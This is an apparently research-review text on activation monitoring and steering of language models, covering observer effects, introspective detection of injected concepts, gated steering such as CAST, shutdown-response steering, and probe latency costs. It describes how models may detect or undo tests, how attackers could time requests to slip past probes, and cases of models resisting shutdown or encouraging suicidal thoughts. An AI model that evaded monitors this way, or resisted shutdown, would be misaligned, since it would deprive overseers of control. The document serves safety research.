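With enough noise, a model's answer depends on the network and the noise and hardly at all on the question. Ren and colleagues split the activations of a noisy network into a part that grows with the noise and a part that depends on the input but stays within fixed limits. Suppose an input gives answer A a score of 5 and answer B a score of 3, and one draw of noise with strength σ adds 0.1σ to A and 0.4σ to B. At σ = 1, the scores are 5.1 and 3.4, and A wins. At σ = 10, they are 6 and 7, and B wins. At σ = 100, the noise alone gives B a lead of 30, so B wins for almost any input.

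This is a reason to keep the noise small, but even moderate noise can produce the behaviour a monitor is meant to detect. Ren and colleagues cite work by Shahani and colleagues in which adding noise to the activations weakened language models' safety guardrails. If a model gives a harmful answer only under noise, the test may have caused it.

Adding more of a steering vector does not always give more of its concept, and adding two vectors does not always give both concepts. Researchers often assume otherwise because they take a direction to stand for a concept. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) provides counterexamples to both assumptions. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model toward a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer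 toward their own task, but whose sum steers toward a third, unrelated task.

Suppose a monitor adds a "deception" vector at strength 2 and the answer becomes less honest. Hewitt's vector shows that strength 4 could have an entirely different effect, although the usual assumption is that it would have the same effect more strongly. An operator who had checked the vector's meaning only at strength 2 would then misread the test at strength 4.

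Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, whereas an operator would more likely use a difference of averages. Hewitt describes averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces as odd, unnatural objects too, and does not consider them less likely to behave strangely. The experiments prove that such vectors exist, but do not show that ordinary steering vectors behave in the same way, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. Another reason for caution is the earlier experiment in which a vector made for a different task steered Qwen at least as well as the right one.

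### Models that report the change

The observer effect can also come from the way a model responds to being tested. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examined whether Claude models can report changes to their own activations. For each of 50 words, Lindsey computed a vector by recording the activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to its activations while it answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and then identified the right concept.

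Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. It typically failed to report weak injections, and very strong ones garbled its output. The results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection. On these figures, Opus 4.1 would seldom have reported a test that the prompt did not mention. Newer models may do better, since Opus 4.1 dates from 2025 and, along with Opus 4, did best among the models Lindsey tried.

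Other researchers have questioned how much of this is detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) traces the apparent detection in Llama-3.1-8B to a general shift towards answering "yes". The injection raised the score for "yes" just as much on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey had checked Opus 4.1 for such a shift and found none, so the explanation may apply only to small models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tested five open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and found that those that passed a two-way detection test failed a three-way one. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), two far larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, detected that something was unusual but often named the wrong concept.

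A tester cannot rely on a model's denial that it has been perturbed. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied by default that concepts had been injected, although its residual stream contained a clear detection signal that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6 percentage points.

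Training can make detection far more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report injected concepts. Before training, the models detected between 0% and 8% of injections. Afterwards, the best model detected 95.5% of injections of concepts that were not in its training data, with no false alarms. Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. On factual questions, the trained models gave the wrong answer favoured by the steering more often than the untrained ones, partly because the untrained models more often produced garbled text under strong steering, which did not count as the wrong answer.

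A model's ability to detect perturbations could affect safety tests that companies already run. In a LessWrong discussion, *emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, one commenter gives the example of Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company subtracted a vector linked to the model's awareness of being evaluated. If a model can detect the subtraction, the method becomes a poor way to convince it that it isn't being tested. The commenter suspects that current models don't yet detect such changes well enough for this to matter much.

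### Models that recover from the change

A model can also undo the effect of a test without reporting anything about its activations. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain how to do everyday and technical tasks while steering them towards an unrelated subject. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explained probability fairly well, although the steering was still on.

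With steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of trials, and the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering caused the behaviour.

It is less clear that the model detects anything inside itself. The researchers also gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, and it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. The off-topic text is therefore enough to explain why the model stops and starts again, but it does not fully explain how the model then stays on topic while the steering continues.

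A tester who judges an answer by its ending can underestimate the effect of steering. In the probability example, someone who read only the final explanation would have concluded that the steering had little effect. The prompt can make this mistake more likely by helping the model recover. When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to stop and get back on track after any digression, Llama's rate of successful recovery rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Two products that use the same model with different standing instructions might therefore give different results on the same test.

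### What controls can rule out

Researchers who use active tests have long known about some of these problems. Their usual precaution, which Jalal-Kamali also took, is to test a random vector of the same size, to rule out that the size of the change alone is the cause. McKenzie and colleagues used the same logic with ablation. Removing 26 features that seemed to be involved in self-correction cut the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features did not reduce the number of restarts.

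A random vector is a poor control if the model can detect steering. In one of Rivera and Africa's experiments, a trained model detected 89% of ordinary concept vectors and none of the random vectors, though all were the same size. This is partly because the training data included random vectors. But Lindsey found a similar difference in Opus 4.1, which had no such training. Random vectors had to be larger before the model reported them, and even then it reported them in only 9 of 100 trials. So a model might change its behaviour because it has detected the steering, and a random vector would not cause the same change. The tester would then wrongly attribute the difference to the concept. A vector for an unrelated concept, scaled to the same size, would be a better control because the model would be about as likely to detect it.

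Testing at several strengths helps with the problem Hewitt raised. An effect that grows steadily as the strength increases is better evidence that a vector stands for one concept than a single result. The strengths have to be fairly close together, or the tester may miss where the effect changes. McKenzie and colleagues tried ten strengths and found that recovery was most common in a narrow range. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering produced repetitive text. A tester who had tried only one of the higher strengths might have concluded that the model never recovers.

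Forked copies protect the user and improve the comparison, because the tester can set the disturbed answer beside an undisturbed one from the same saved state and run the placebo in another fork. But the disturbed state is just as unnatural in a fork as it would have been in the user's run. An operator still needs other evidence to tell whether the model would ever behave that way without the disturbance, such as the text-only attack that Jiang and colleagues tried on Llama.

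All these studies used benchmark questions or prompts written for research rather than live user traffic, so they give no false-alarm rate for ordinary requests. Anthropic's shadow deployment did provide that rate for its read-only monitor. The missing figure matters most for the noise method, which is the closest of these tests to a working monitor. Users ask many questions that have several good answers, and a high entropy score on those would not mean that anything was wrong. An operator could measure how often this happens by running the method on hidden copies of a sample of real requests, generating about ten extra answers for each.

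## The case for steering an answer as it is written

An active test on a hidden copy may reveal that an answer is going wrong, but it doesn't improve what the user reads, as a live intervention tries to do. The best argument for live intervention comes from conversations that would be dangerous either to continue unchanged or to break off.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied conversations of this kind. The researchers averaged a model's activations when it answers as an ordinary assistant and subtracted the average when it plays other characters, which gives a direction v. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes what happened when Llama 3.3 70B talked to a simulated user in emotional distress. Its activations drifted away from the assistant end of this direction, and it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The remedy, *activation capping*, keeps the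 activation within a safe range:

h' = h + max(0, τ − v·h) v

Here τ is the lowest value of v·h that the operator accepts. If τ is 1, the monitor adds 0.6v when v·h is 0.4 and nothing when v·h is 1.3. In the simulated conversation, capping reduced the harm. A refusal would also have prevented the harmful reply, but it would have left a person in distress without an answer.

The researchers also tried capping on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training). Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, and scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not drop. They chose this capping setting after comparing many on the same tests, so it might do somewhat worse on new ones.

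Steering also acts before the model has written a harmful word, which a filter that reads finished text cannot do. A probe that blocks requests can act just as early. Steering needs no retraining, so an operator can introduce it quickly and withdraw it from new requests at once. If the operator withdraws it in the middle of an answer, its effects remain in the key-value cache.

### From a score to a changed activation

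A gated intervention repeats four steps for every token:

1. Compute the gate's score from the current activation.
2. Compare the score with a threshold.
3. If the score is on the harmful side, add the steering vector at the chosen layers, then let the model pick the next token.
4. Compute the score again for the next token, and stop adding the vector once the score falls back.

The gate should compute its score from a layer below the ones it changes. Otherwise, steering can lower the score and switch the gate off while the danger remains.

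The best-known method of this kind is Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, presented at a conference in 2025. CAST uses two vectors. The condition vector c represents a type of prompt, such as a harmful one, and the behaviour vector v represents what the model should do about it, such as refuse. Apart from a small adjustment, the score is the cosine similarity between the activation and the part of it that lies along c:

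score = |c·h| / (length of c × length of h)

Suppose the activation is h = (3, 1, 0) and the condition vector is c = (0, 1, 0). The score is 1/3.16, or about 0.32. This is above a threshold of 0.2, so CAST adds the steering vector v = (0, 0, 1) with strength 2, and the new activation is (3, 1, 2). A prompt with the activation (3, 0.2, 0) scores about 0.07, so CAST leaves it unchanged.

A search over labelled prompts picks the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold counts as harmful. In Hermes 2 Pro, the gate used the score at layer 7 and opened when it was below 0.048. Most of the experiments took less than an hour to reproduce.

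CAST leaves out the fourth step. It computes the score once, on the prompt, and if the gate opens, it adds the vector for every token of the answer. This saves computation, but CAST cannot start steering when an answer turns harmful halfway through, or stop when steering is no longer needed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that uses a simple probe to decide at each token whether to steer.

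Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table shows refusal rates for four of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 100% | 90.7% | 0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
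| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

Steering makes these models nearly useless unless it is gated. Gated steering makes them refuse far more harmful prompts and only a few more harmless ones. The gain is small for Qwen 1.5 32B, which already refused most harmful prompts.

The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, which a gate can easily distinguish from harmful ones. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *PatchBench*. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. They then generated 19 harmful variants of each request and 10 harmless prompts with similar wording or structure.

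CAST raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 35 to 50 percentage points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 31.2% to 81.5%, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.07 points. But the share of similar harmless prompts that the model did not refuse fell from 97.1% to 70.8%, a loss that did not show up in the MMLU score.

Other methods reduce quality on other tasks. AlphaSteer learns how strongly to steer, under a constraint meant to keep the model useful. On Mistral 7B, it did better than CAST on harmful prompts (73.2% refused, against 67.5%) and on similar harmless ones (95.8% not refused, against 91.4%), but it lowered the MMLU score by 10.29 points, against 1.16 for CAST.

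### Smaller and better-aimed pushes

Three methods from 2026 try to reduce the damage by changing less. The first, from September, changes fewer entries of the activation. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, point out that once CAST's gate opens, it adds the whole vector, including to entries (which they call neurons) that have nothing to do with the unwanted behaviour. GAPS steers an entry only if it passes two tests:

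- The entry must have distinguished unwanted from wanted text in the training examples. With 700 examples of each, its AUC has to lie outside a range of about 0.39 to 0.61.
- Its current value must be more typical of unwanted text than of wanted text. If an entry averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on harmless text, with the same spread, GAPS pushes it at 1.4 but leaves it alone at 0.3.

The new activation is

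h' = h + α g (m ∘ v)

where g is the output of the ordinary gate, m is a list of ones and zeros, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. Suppose h = (3, 1, 0), the gate is fully open and the full push is (−1, −2, 1). Ordinary steering gives (2, −1, 1). If only the first entry passes both tests, GAPS gives (2, 1, 0).

The researchers gave two small models the openings of texts that tend to turn toxic, and counted the toxic continuations. They added GAPS to CAST and to DSAS, a method that scales the push with a probe's score. For each method, they report the strength that worked best within fixed limits on quality loss. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%, and the probability of the correct answer on MMLU could fall by at most 3%.

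| Method | Toxic continuations, Gemma-3 4B | Toxic continuations, Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

The best result, 0.48%, used nearly all of the allowed drop in MMLU, where the probability of a correct answer fell from 0.586 to 0.569. Most of the gain came from the second test, which suggests that whether an entry currently shows the behaviour matters more than whether it ever can. These figures are good evidence for aiming the push more narrowly, but they provide little evidence about conversations, since the models only continued short texts.

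In March 2026, Kang and Kim introduced steering with dynamic rejection, which checks each steering change before using it, in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*. The method makes a model attend more to its instructions by multiplying the cached keys of the instruction tokens by 100. At each step, the software computes the next-token probabilities with and without steering. It accepts the steered version only if the most likely token with steering has at least half the probability of the most likely token without steering, with both probabilities taken from the unsteered run. If the most likely unsteered token has a probability of 0.40, a steered choice with an unsteered probability of 0.25 passes and one with 0.10 fails. After a failure, the software halves the number of steered layers and tries again. If every attempt fails, it uses the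 original probabilities.

On Llama 3.1 8B, steering with dynamic rejection raised the average score on three tests of instruction following from 70.0 to 76.5. According to a language model judge, the share of answers that achieved the prompt's main goal rose from 84.8% to 91.7%, and the quality of the text hardly changed. Dynamic rejection also avoided the loss of accuracy seen with PASTA, an older method that steers with a fixed strength. On mathematics problems that required a set format, PASTA raised correct formatting from 79.2% to 98.9% but cut correct answers from 82.7% to 62.7%. With dynamic rejection, 99.1% of answers were correctly formatted and 86.9% were correct.

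Kang and Kim did not test the method on safety, where the same check could block a correction when the model is confidently doing the wrong thing. Suppose a jailbreak leads the model to give a probability of 0.95 to the token that begins a harmful answer and 0.02 to the one that begins a refusal. The check would reject the refusal as implausible, because it protects quality by allowing only corrections that the model was already fairly close to making.

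Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tested a minimum-step policy, which uses the smallest push that works. In simulated scenarios, the model answered STOP to accept a shutdown or KEEP to leave the process running. If a classifier gave at least a 0.45 probability that a scenario was about shutdown, and the model's answer was KEEP, the software tried up to five steering strengths, starting with the smallest. It accepted the first that changed the answer to STOP without moving much probability to tokens that were not valid answers. If none did, it kept the original answer.

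On scenarios held out from training, the policy changed 2 of 84 eligible answers, and it changed none of 192 answers to unrelated questions. The second result is weak evidence that the policy is selective, because it accepts only changes from KEEP to STOP and those questions had no KEEP or STOP answer. Both changed answers came from scenarios in which the model already chose STOP when the two options appeared in the other order, so the push seems to have tipped decisions that were nearly balanced. The policy also depends on knowing which answer is right, and an operator who knows that could replace KEEP with STOP without changing the activations.

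### Does the model have a safe range?

These methods assume that some strength exists at which the unwanted behaviour falls and everything else stays roughly the same. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, a position paper from October, argue that evaluators should measure this instead of assuming it. Safety tests usually ask whether a system recognises unsafe material. Park and colleagues would also report how well someone can control the model from inside, in four parts:

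- whether a probe can find the safety signal in the activations
- whether the signal depends on the combination of image and text, since the paper is about models that process both
- whether editing the signal changes it, or changes the model's behaviour
- whether the same edit leaves harmless inputs alone

Researchers tested suppressing features in two models, using harm that arises only when an image and a text appear together. In LlavaGuard, a model built for safety work, suppressing four to eight features removed the signal of harm and left harmless inputs unaffected. This safe range was narrow, since suppressing only one feature made harmless inputs look openly harmful, and suppressing many more than eight also disrupted them.

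In Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers found no safe range for steering, although a probe identified the type of harm with about 88% accuracy. The probe was just as confident when they removed the image, so it had not detected the combination. An operator who looked only at the probe's accuracy might have built a gate on it and expected steering to work.

Even in LlavaGuard, the effect on the model's answers was much smaller than the effect inside the model. Deleting 5% of the relevant features cut the internal probability of harm from 87.3% to zero. When the researchers applied a milder edit while the model wrote, harmful answers fell from 95.5% to 92.0% according to one judge model, and from 91.0% to 83.5% according to another. The model did not refuse any harmless requests.

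The proposal seems right for operators who are considering live interventions, since they would learn before launch whether a safe range exists. A bad result is harder to interpret, because Park and colleagues tested one layer and one way of splitting activations into features, and another method might find a safe range in Qwen. Outside evaluators could not run the test on most commercial models, because they have no access to the activations.

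### Refusing, switching models, prompting or retraining

Most of the safety results for CAST concern refusals, but an operator with a working gate can refuse every time without steering, by sending a fixed message whenever the gate opens. The refusal vector is less reliable. Even when Lee and colleagues applied it to every prompt, the small model Danube 3 refused only 77.1% of the harmful ones, and Qwen 1.5 32B refused 84.4%. Steering is therefore hard to justify for producing refusals. It makes more sense for changes that a fixed message cannot make, such as keeping Llama in its assistant role with a distressed user.

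A visible switch to another model can also keep such a conversation going. The second model has to process the whole conversation again, and its style may differ. But it runs in the same state its developers tested, and the operator can tell the user about the switch when it happens. None of the studies in this section compared steering with such a switch, so steering's advantage over the most similar alternative is unproven.

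There is more evidence on prompting, which adds an instruction to the prompt and does not edit the activations directly. *AxBench* (2025), a large benchmark of ways to control language models, found steering "far behind" simple prompting and fine-tuning, although one new steering method partly closed the gap. *Steer Like the LLM* (May 2026) reported that steering methods still struggle to beat prompting. Its proposed method, which learns from how a prompt changes activations, did beat prompting on AxBench, but its answers were somewhat less relevant to the question. Combining steering with a prompt also helped.

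*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues, in response to AxBench, that steering with sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into features, can outperform simple baselines. Its test tries 20 steering strengths for each feature and keeps the best, while the prompts have no setting to tune. This is a reasonable way to find out what steering can achieve, but an operator would have to repeat this tuning for every behaviour.

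Some direct comparisons favour steering over prompting. When Lee and colleagues tried to make a model answer only one type of request and refuse all others, CAST enforced the rule better than a prompt did for most types. In Kang and Kim's tests, dynamic rejection averaged 76.5 against 71.2 for prompting with worked examples, although the two were almost level on the formatted mathematics problems. These results suggest that steering can enforce a rule that a model follows poorly from a prompt alone. They don't overturn the general finding, since both come from small models and from researchers testing their own methods.

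The effects of steering are also harder to predict than the case for it implies. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that results varied considerably with the type of behaviour. Increasing the steering strength first strengthened the intended trait, then weakened it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* notes that nearly all evaluations use a single question and answer, and cites evidence that such tests overestimate how well steering works. This is a problem because steering is most useful in long conversations.

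Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the operator doesn't have to run anything alongside the model afterwards. The review *From Weights to Activations* (2026) cites one experiment in which steering changed flattery about as effectively as fine-tuning did. Direct comparisons on safety, however, have favored permanent changes to the weights. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns steering vectors into permanent weight edits, and on Llama 2 7B it scored 88.2% for safety and 28.0% for usefulness. AUSteer, which steers the model as it writes, came close on safety (87.5%) only at a setting that reduced its usefulness to 16.0%. At a gentler setting, AUSteer was slightly more useful than the edited model (30.2%) but scored 77.2% for safety.

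In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compared CAST with another weight edit. They found the small part of a network that matters most for refusing a given type of request, then retrained only that part, which made up less than 5% of the weights. The table shows refusals of prompts about planning crimes and of harmless prompts.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, crime | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Gemma 3 4B, crime | Gemma 3 4B, harmless |
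|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 42.2% | 1.2% | 34.8% | 0.4% |
| Always steered | 84.6% | 25.0% | 90.2% | 68.0% |
| CAST | 81.8% | 1.8% | 78.4% | 19.4% |
| Weight edit | 83.6% | 2.6% | 90.8% | 2.8% |

On Llama the two methods performed about equally well, and on Gemma the edit was clearly better. CAST also failed completely in some cases. On crime prompts, Llama 3.2 1B had exactly the same refusal rates with CAST as with constant steering, as if the gate had opened for every prompt. On sexual content, the gate for Llama 3.2 3B seems to have hardly opened.

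Poor tuning may explain part of this. Lee and colleagues warn that CAST is highly sensitive to its settings, and useful thresholds were below 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr. Kasliwal and colleagues also chose the strength of their own edit under a limit on refusals of harmless requests, which probably helped it. But on Llama 3.1 8B, the version of their edit for refusing sexual content lowered the model's score on a test of instruction following by 8.5 points.

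If the problem is lasting and the operator controls the weights, editing them looks like the better choice. Testers can examine the edited model before release, and every user then gets that same model, with no gate that could fail during use. Steering is more useful in the days before such an edit is ready, when an operator has found a dangerous behaviour and would otherwise have to leave it in place or block every conversation in which it might occur.

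## What each kind of monitor costs in latency and compute

A model with edited weights takes no more compute to run than the original, but a monitor adds computation to every request it covers. Developers often call the addition negligible, and for probes and steering they are usually right about the amount of arithmetic. Users and operators, however, notice latency and throughput. *Latency* is the delay before text arrives, measured to the first token or to the end of the answer. *Throughput* is the number of tokens a server produces per second across all users, which determines how much hardware the operator has to buy. A monitor can clearly worsen one of these while barely changing the other.

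### Counting the operations

Suppose a model has 40 layers, activations of 8,192 numbers and 20 billion active parameters. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for any one token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. Each one accounts for about one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about 40 billion operations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule and notes that it leaves out the computation needed to attend to earlier text.

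A linear probe multiplies 8,192 pairs of numbers and adds up the results, which takes about 16,000 operations, or one part in 2.4 million of the model's 40 billion. Adding a steering vector takes the same number, because the software multiplies each entry by the steering strength and adds it to the activation. Ablation takes about twice as many, because it first measures the activation's component along the direction and then subtracts it. Steering at ten layers adds one part in 240,000.

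A guard model, a separate classifier that reads the text, takes far more compute. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) contrasts its activation score, which takes a single dot product, with a guard, which takes a complete extra forward pass. A guard with 8 billion active parameters that reads everything once adds 40% to the arithmetic of the model assumed here, and more if it rereads the conversation with each new message.

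A hidden copy requires a whole extra run unless it can reuse saved work. At 40 billion operations per token, a request with a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer takes 420 trillion operations, and a second run from scratch doubles that. A fork that shares the saved prompt state processes only its own 500 answer tokens, which takes 20 trillion operations, or 4.8% of the original request. Ten such forks add 48%, while ten runs from scratch would add 1,000%.

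Sharing the prompt's cache among forks also saves memory. Li and colleagues give a figure of 320 KiB of cache per token for a 70-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the prompt takes up about 3 GiB and each fork adds only about 156 MiB.

The saving is large here because the prompt is long and the answer is short. If a model receives 1,000 tokens and then writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a fork adds 91% to the compute. The overhead also depends on the layer where the perturbation starts. If the test in the first example perturbs the whole prompt at layer 30, the server has to recompute the last ten layers for all 10,000 prompt tokens, and one fork adds about 29% instead of 4.8%.

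A fork that needs little compute can still take a long time, because it generates its answer one token at a time. A 500-token fork takes about as long as the user's 500-token answer. The two can run side by side in the same batch, but if the operator wants the test result before showing the user anything, the user has to wait for the whole answer instead of just its first token.

### Testing every site, and a cheaper estimate

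Patching takes the most compute of any test if the operator doesn't know in advance where to look. Each run can test only one site, because two patches in the same run would mix their effects. Dividing the prompt into 25 stretches and patching each one at every layer of a 40-layer model takes 1,000 runs for a single request. Starting each run from a saved state avoids some of the work, but the total is still far more compute than a live service could devote to one user.

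Testing single activation entries makes sweeps even larger. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) count 131,072 entries in Llama 2 7B, 4,096 in each of 32 layers. When they changed entries one at a time, they tried only a sample, such as every hundredth entry in the output of one feed-forward block.

The overhead of a small sweep can be acceptable. Before the model starts to answer, Kang and Kim's dynamic-rejection method steers each layer separately, measures how far the activations shift, and ranks the layers by their influence. It does this once per request, so the ranking adds little time per token to a long answer but takes up most of the total time for a very short one.

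*Attribution patching* estimates the results of a full sweep without doing one. It uses the gradient g, a list showing how much the output score would rise for a small increase in each entry of the activation:

change in score ≈ g·(h* − h)

Here h is the original activation and h* is the one the tester would patch in. In the earlier example, the score for "yes" is twice the first entry, so g = (2, 0, 0). Replacing h = (3, 1, 0) with h* = (1, 4, 2) changes the first entry by −2, so the estimate is −4. This matches the actual change in the score, which falls from 6 to 2.

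The estimate is exact only because the score is linear. If the later layers squared the first entry instead, the gradient at 3 would be 6 and the estimate would be −12, but going from 3 to 1 would change the score from 9 to 1, or by −8. Patching often replaces an activation with a very different one, so such errors are to be expected. A sensible procedure is to use the estimate to pick the twenty or so most promising sites, then patch those.

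The backward pass saves compute by calculating the gradients at every site together. When the weights stay fixed, it takes roughly as much compute as a forward run. The estimate also needs one forward run on the original input and one on the alternative, so it takes the compute of about three runs instead of 1,000.

A backward pass also needs intermediate results from every layer, which a serving engine normally discards. Keeping just the residual stream for a 10,000-token prompt would take about 6.6 GB of memory at two bytes per number. An operator would therefore probably run attribution patching on a separate copy of the model, after the user has received the answer.

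Feng and colleagues avoid even the backward pass by comparing pairs of right and wrong answers and counting how often each activation entry is higher for the right one. They justify the count with the same straight-line approximation. On Gemma 2 9B, collecting the activations for seven tasks took under 15 minutes on one GPU. Steering the entries chosen this way gave an average accuracy of 84.0% on five of the tasks, compared with 79.1% for randomly chosen entries. So a ranking that takes little compute can find useful places to intervene, although it doesn't measure the effect of any particular patch.

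### What Reflection AI measured

In November 2026, Reflection AI published the cost of running a probe on a large model under realistic load. The model, Beam, has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. The Iris Cyber Probe reads Beam's activations at one layer to detect both requests for help with cyberattacks and responses that provide it.

The probe compresses each 5,120-number activation to 64 features and uses them to update a running state of 128 numbers, so its score also reflects earlier messages. This takes about 688,000 operations per token, or 1/67,000 of Beam's own computation. Because the state has a fixed size, the number of operations per token doesn't grow with the conversation. The team also tried a probe that attends to all earlier tokens. It was no better at locating harm, and by the team's formulas it would need about 150 times as many operations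 for a 200,000-token conversation.

Alfano and colleagues also compared the probe with language models that read the text. In the test conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, caught 72.7%. The probe wrongly flagged more harmless passages at these settings (10.8% against 7.2%), but it still did better when the team compared the two at equal false-alarm rates. On isolated requests, the language models did better at low false-alarm rates.

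To measure the overhead, the team served Beam on four Nvidia B300 GPUs to between 1 and 64 simultaneous users, using recorded agent sessions as the workload. The probe either shared one of the four GPUs or ran alone on a fifth. Each user's software held back every token until the probe had scored it. The table shows the results for 64 users.

| | No probe | Probe shares a GPU | Probe has its own GPU |
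|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Loss of throughput | – | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Median time to complete a response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

On the shared GPU, the median time to the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

The 4.8% loss is about 3,000 times the probe's share of the arithmetic. Roughly 0.8 percentage points of it come from a slightly longer measuring period in the shared setup. Most of the rest probably comes from moving activations, scheduling the extra work and competing with the model for the GPU, which are not included in a count of operations.

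The 0.6% loss in throughput is too small to distinguish from no loss, because throughput without any probe drifted by up to 1.4% between control runs. But that figure doesn't account for the extra GPU in this setup, which uses five GPUs to do the work of four and so lowers throughput per GPU by about 20%. That loss would be smaller if one scoring GPU could serve several groups, but the benchmark gave each group its own. Responses also took 11% longer than without the probe, and 18% longer when the probe shared a GPU.

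Much of that wait may be avoidable. The team replayed 1,282 recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe flagged 1,171 of them before the answer began and only 24 more during the answer. Without the probe, 8.27% of all attempted attacks had succeeded. That rate falls to 0.56% if every flagged attack counts as blocked, and to 0.72% if only those flagged before the answer count. So an operator could hold back only the first token and keep nearly all the protection. However, the attackers had no feedback from the probe. Attackers who knew that only the first token was held back might try to move the harmful request or its effects to a later point.

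### When the answer waits for a probe

Undercurrent, Khatri's probe library, lets an operator choose for each probe whether the model waits for it. An *inline* probe runs between steps of the model's computation and can abort the request before the user receives the next token. An *asynchronous* probe receives its copy of the activation through a queue while the model keeps running.

For inline probes, Khatri gives a formula for the delay:

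added time per token ≈ m₁(c + t₁) + m₂(c + t₂) + …

Here m₁ is the number of activations the first probe reads per token, t₁ is the time it spends on each, and c is the time to copy an activation from the GPU to main memory. The second probe has m₂ and t₂, and so on. In Khatri's tests, a small neural network used as a probe took 0.16 milliseconds per activation, so eight of them added 1.28 milliseconds to each token.

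The formula does not include the model's size, so the same probes take a larger share of the time when the model is fast. On Khatri's test machine, each token took about 47 milliseconds, and the probes' 1.28 milliseconds was 2.7% of that. On a server that produced a token every 10 milliseconds, it would be 13%.

The tests ran GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, on a laptop without using a GPU. Throughput with probes stayed within 7% of throughput without them, but the unprobed runs varied by about 5%. Khatri draws no overhead figure from these runs and makes no claim about GPUs. The results are good evidence that the software works as designed, but little evidence of how it would perform in a commercial service.

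An asynchronous probe doesn't delay the answer, but it may fall behind. Khatri tested this with a deliberately slow probe that needed 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model needed per token. With a queue of four, the software discarded about half of the activations, and the model kept its normal speed. When Khatri set the software to keep every activation, the queue filled, the model had to wait for the probe, and throughput fell by 53%. An operator with a slow probe has to accept either gaps in the monitoring or a slower service. Even a fast asynchronous probe may raise its alarm after the user has read the harmful text.

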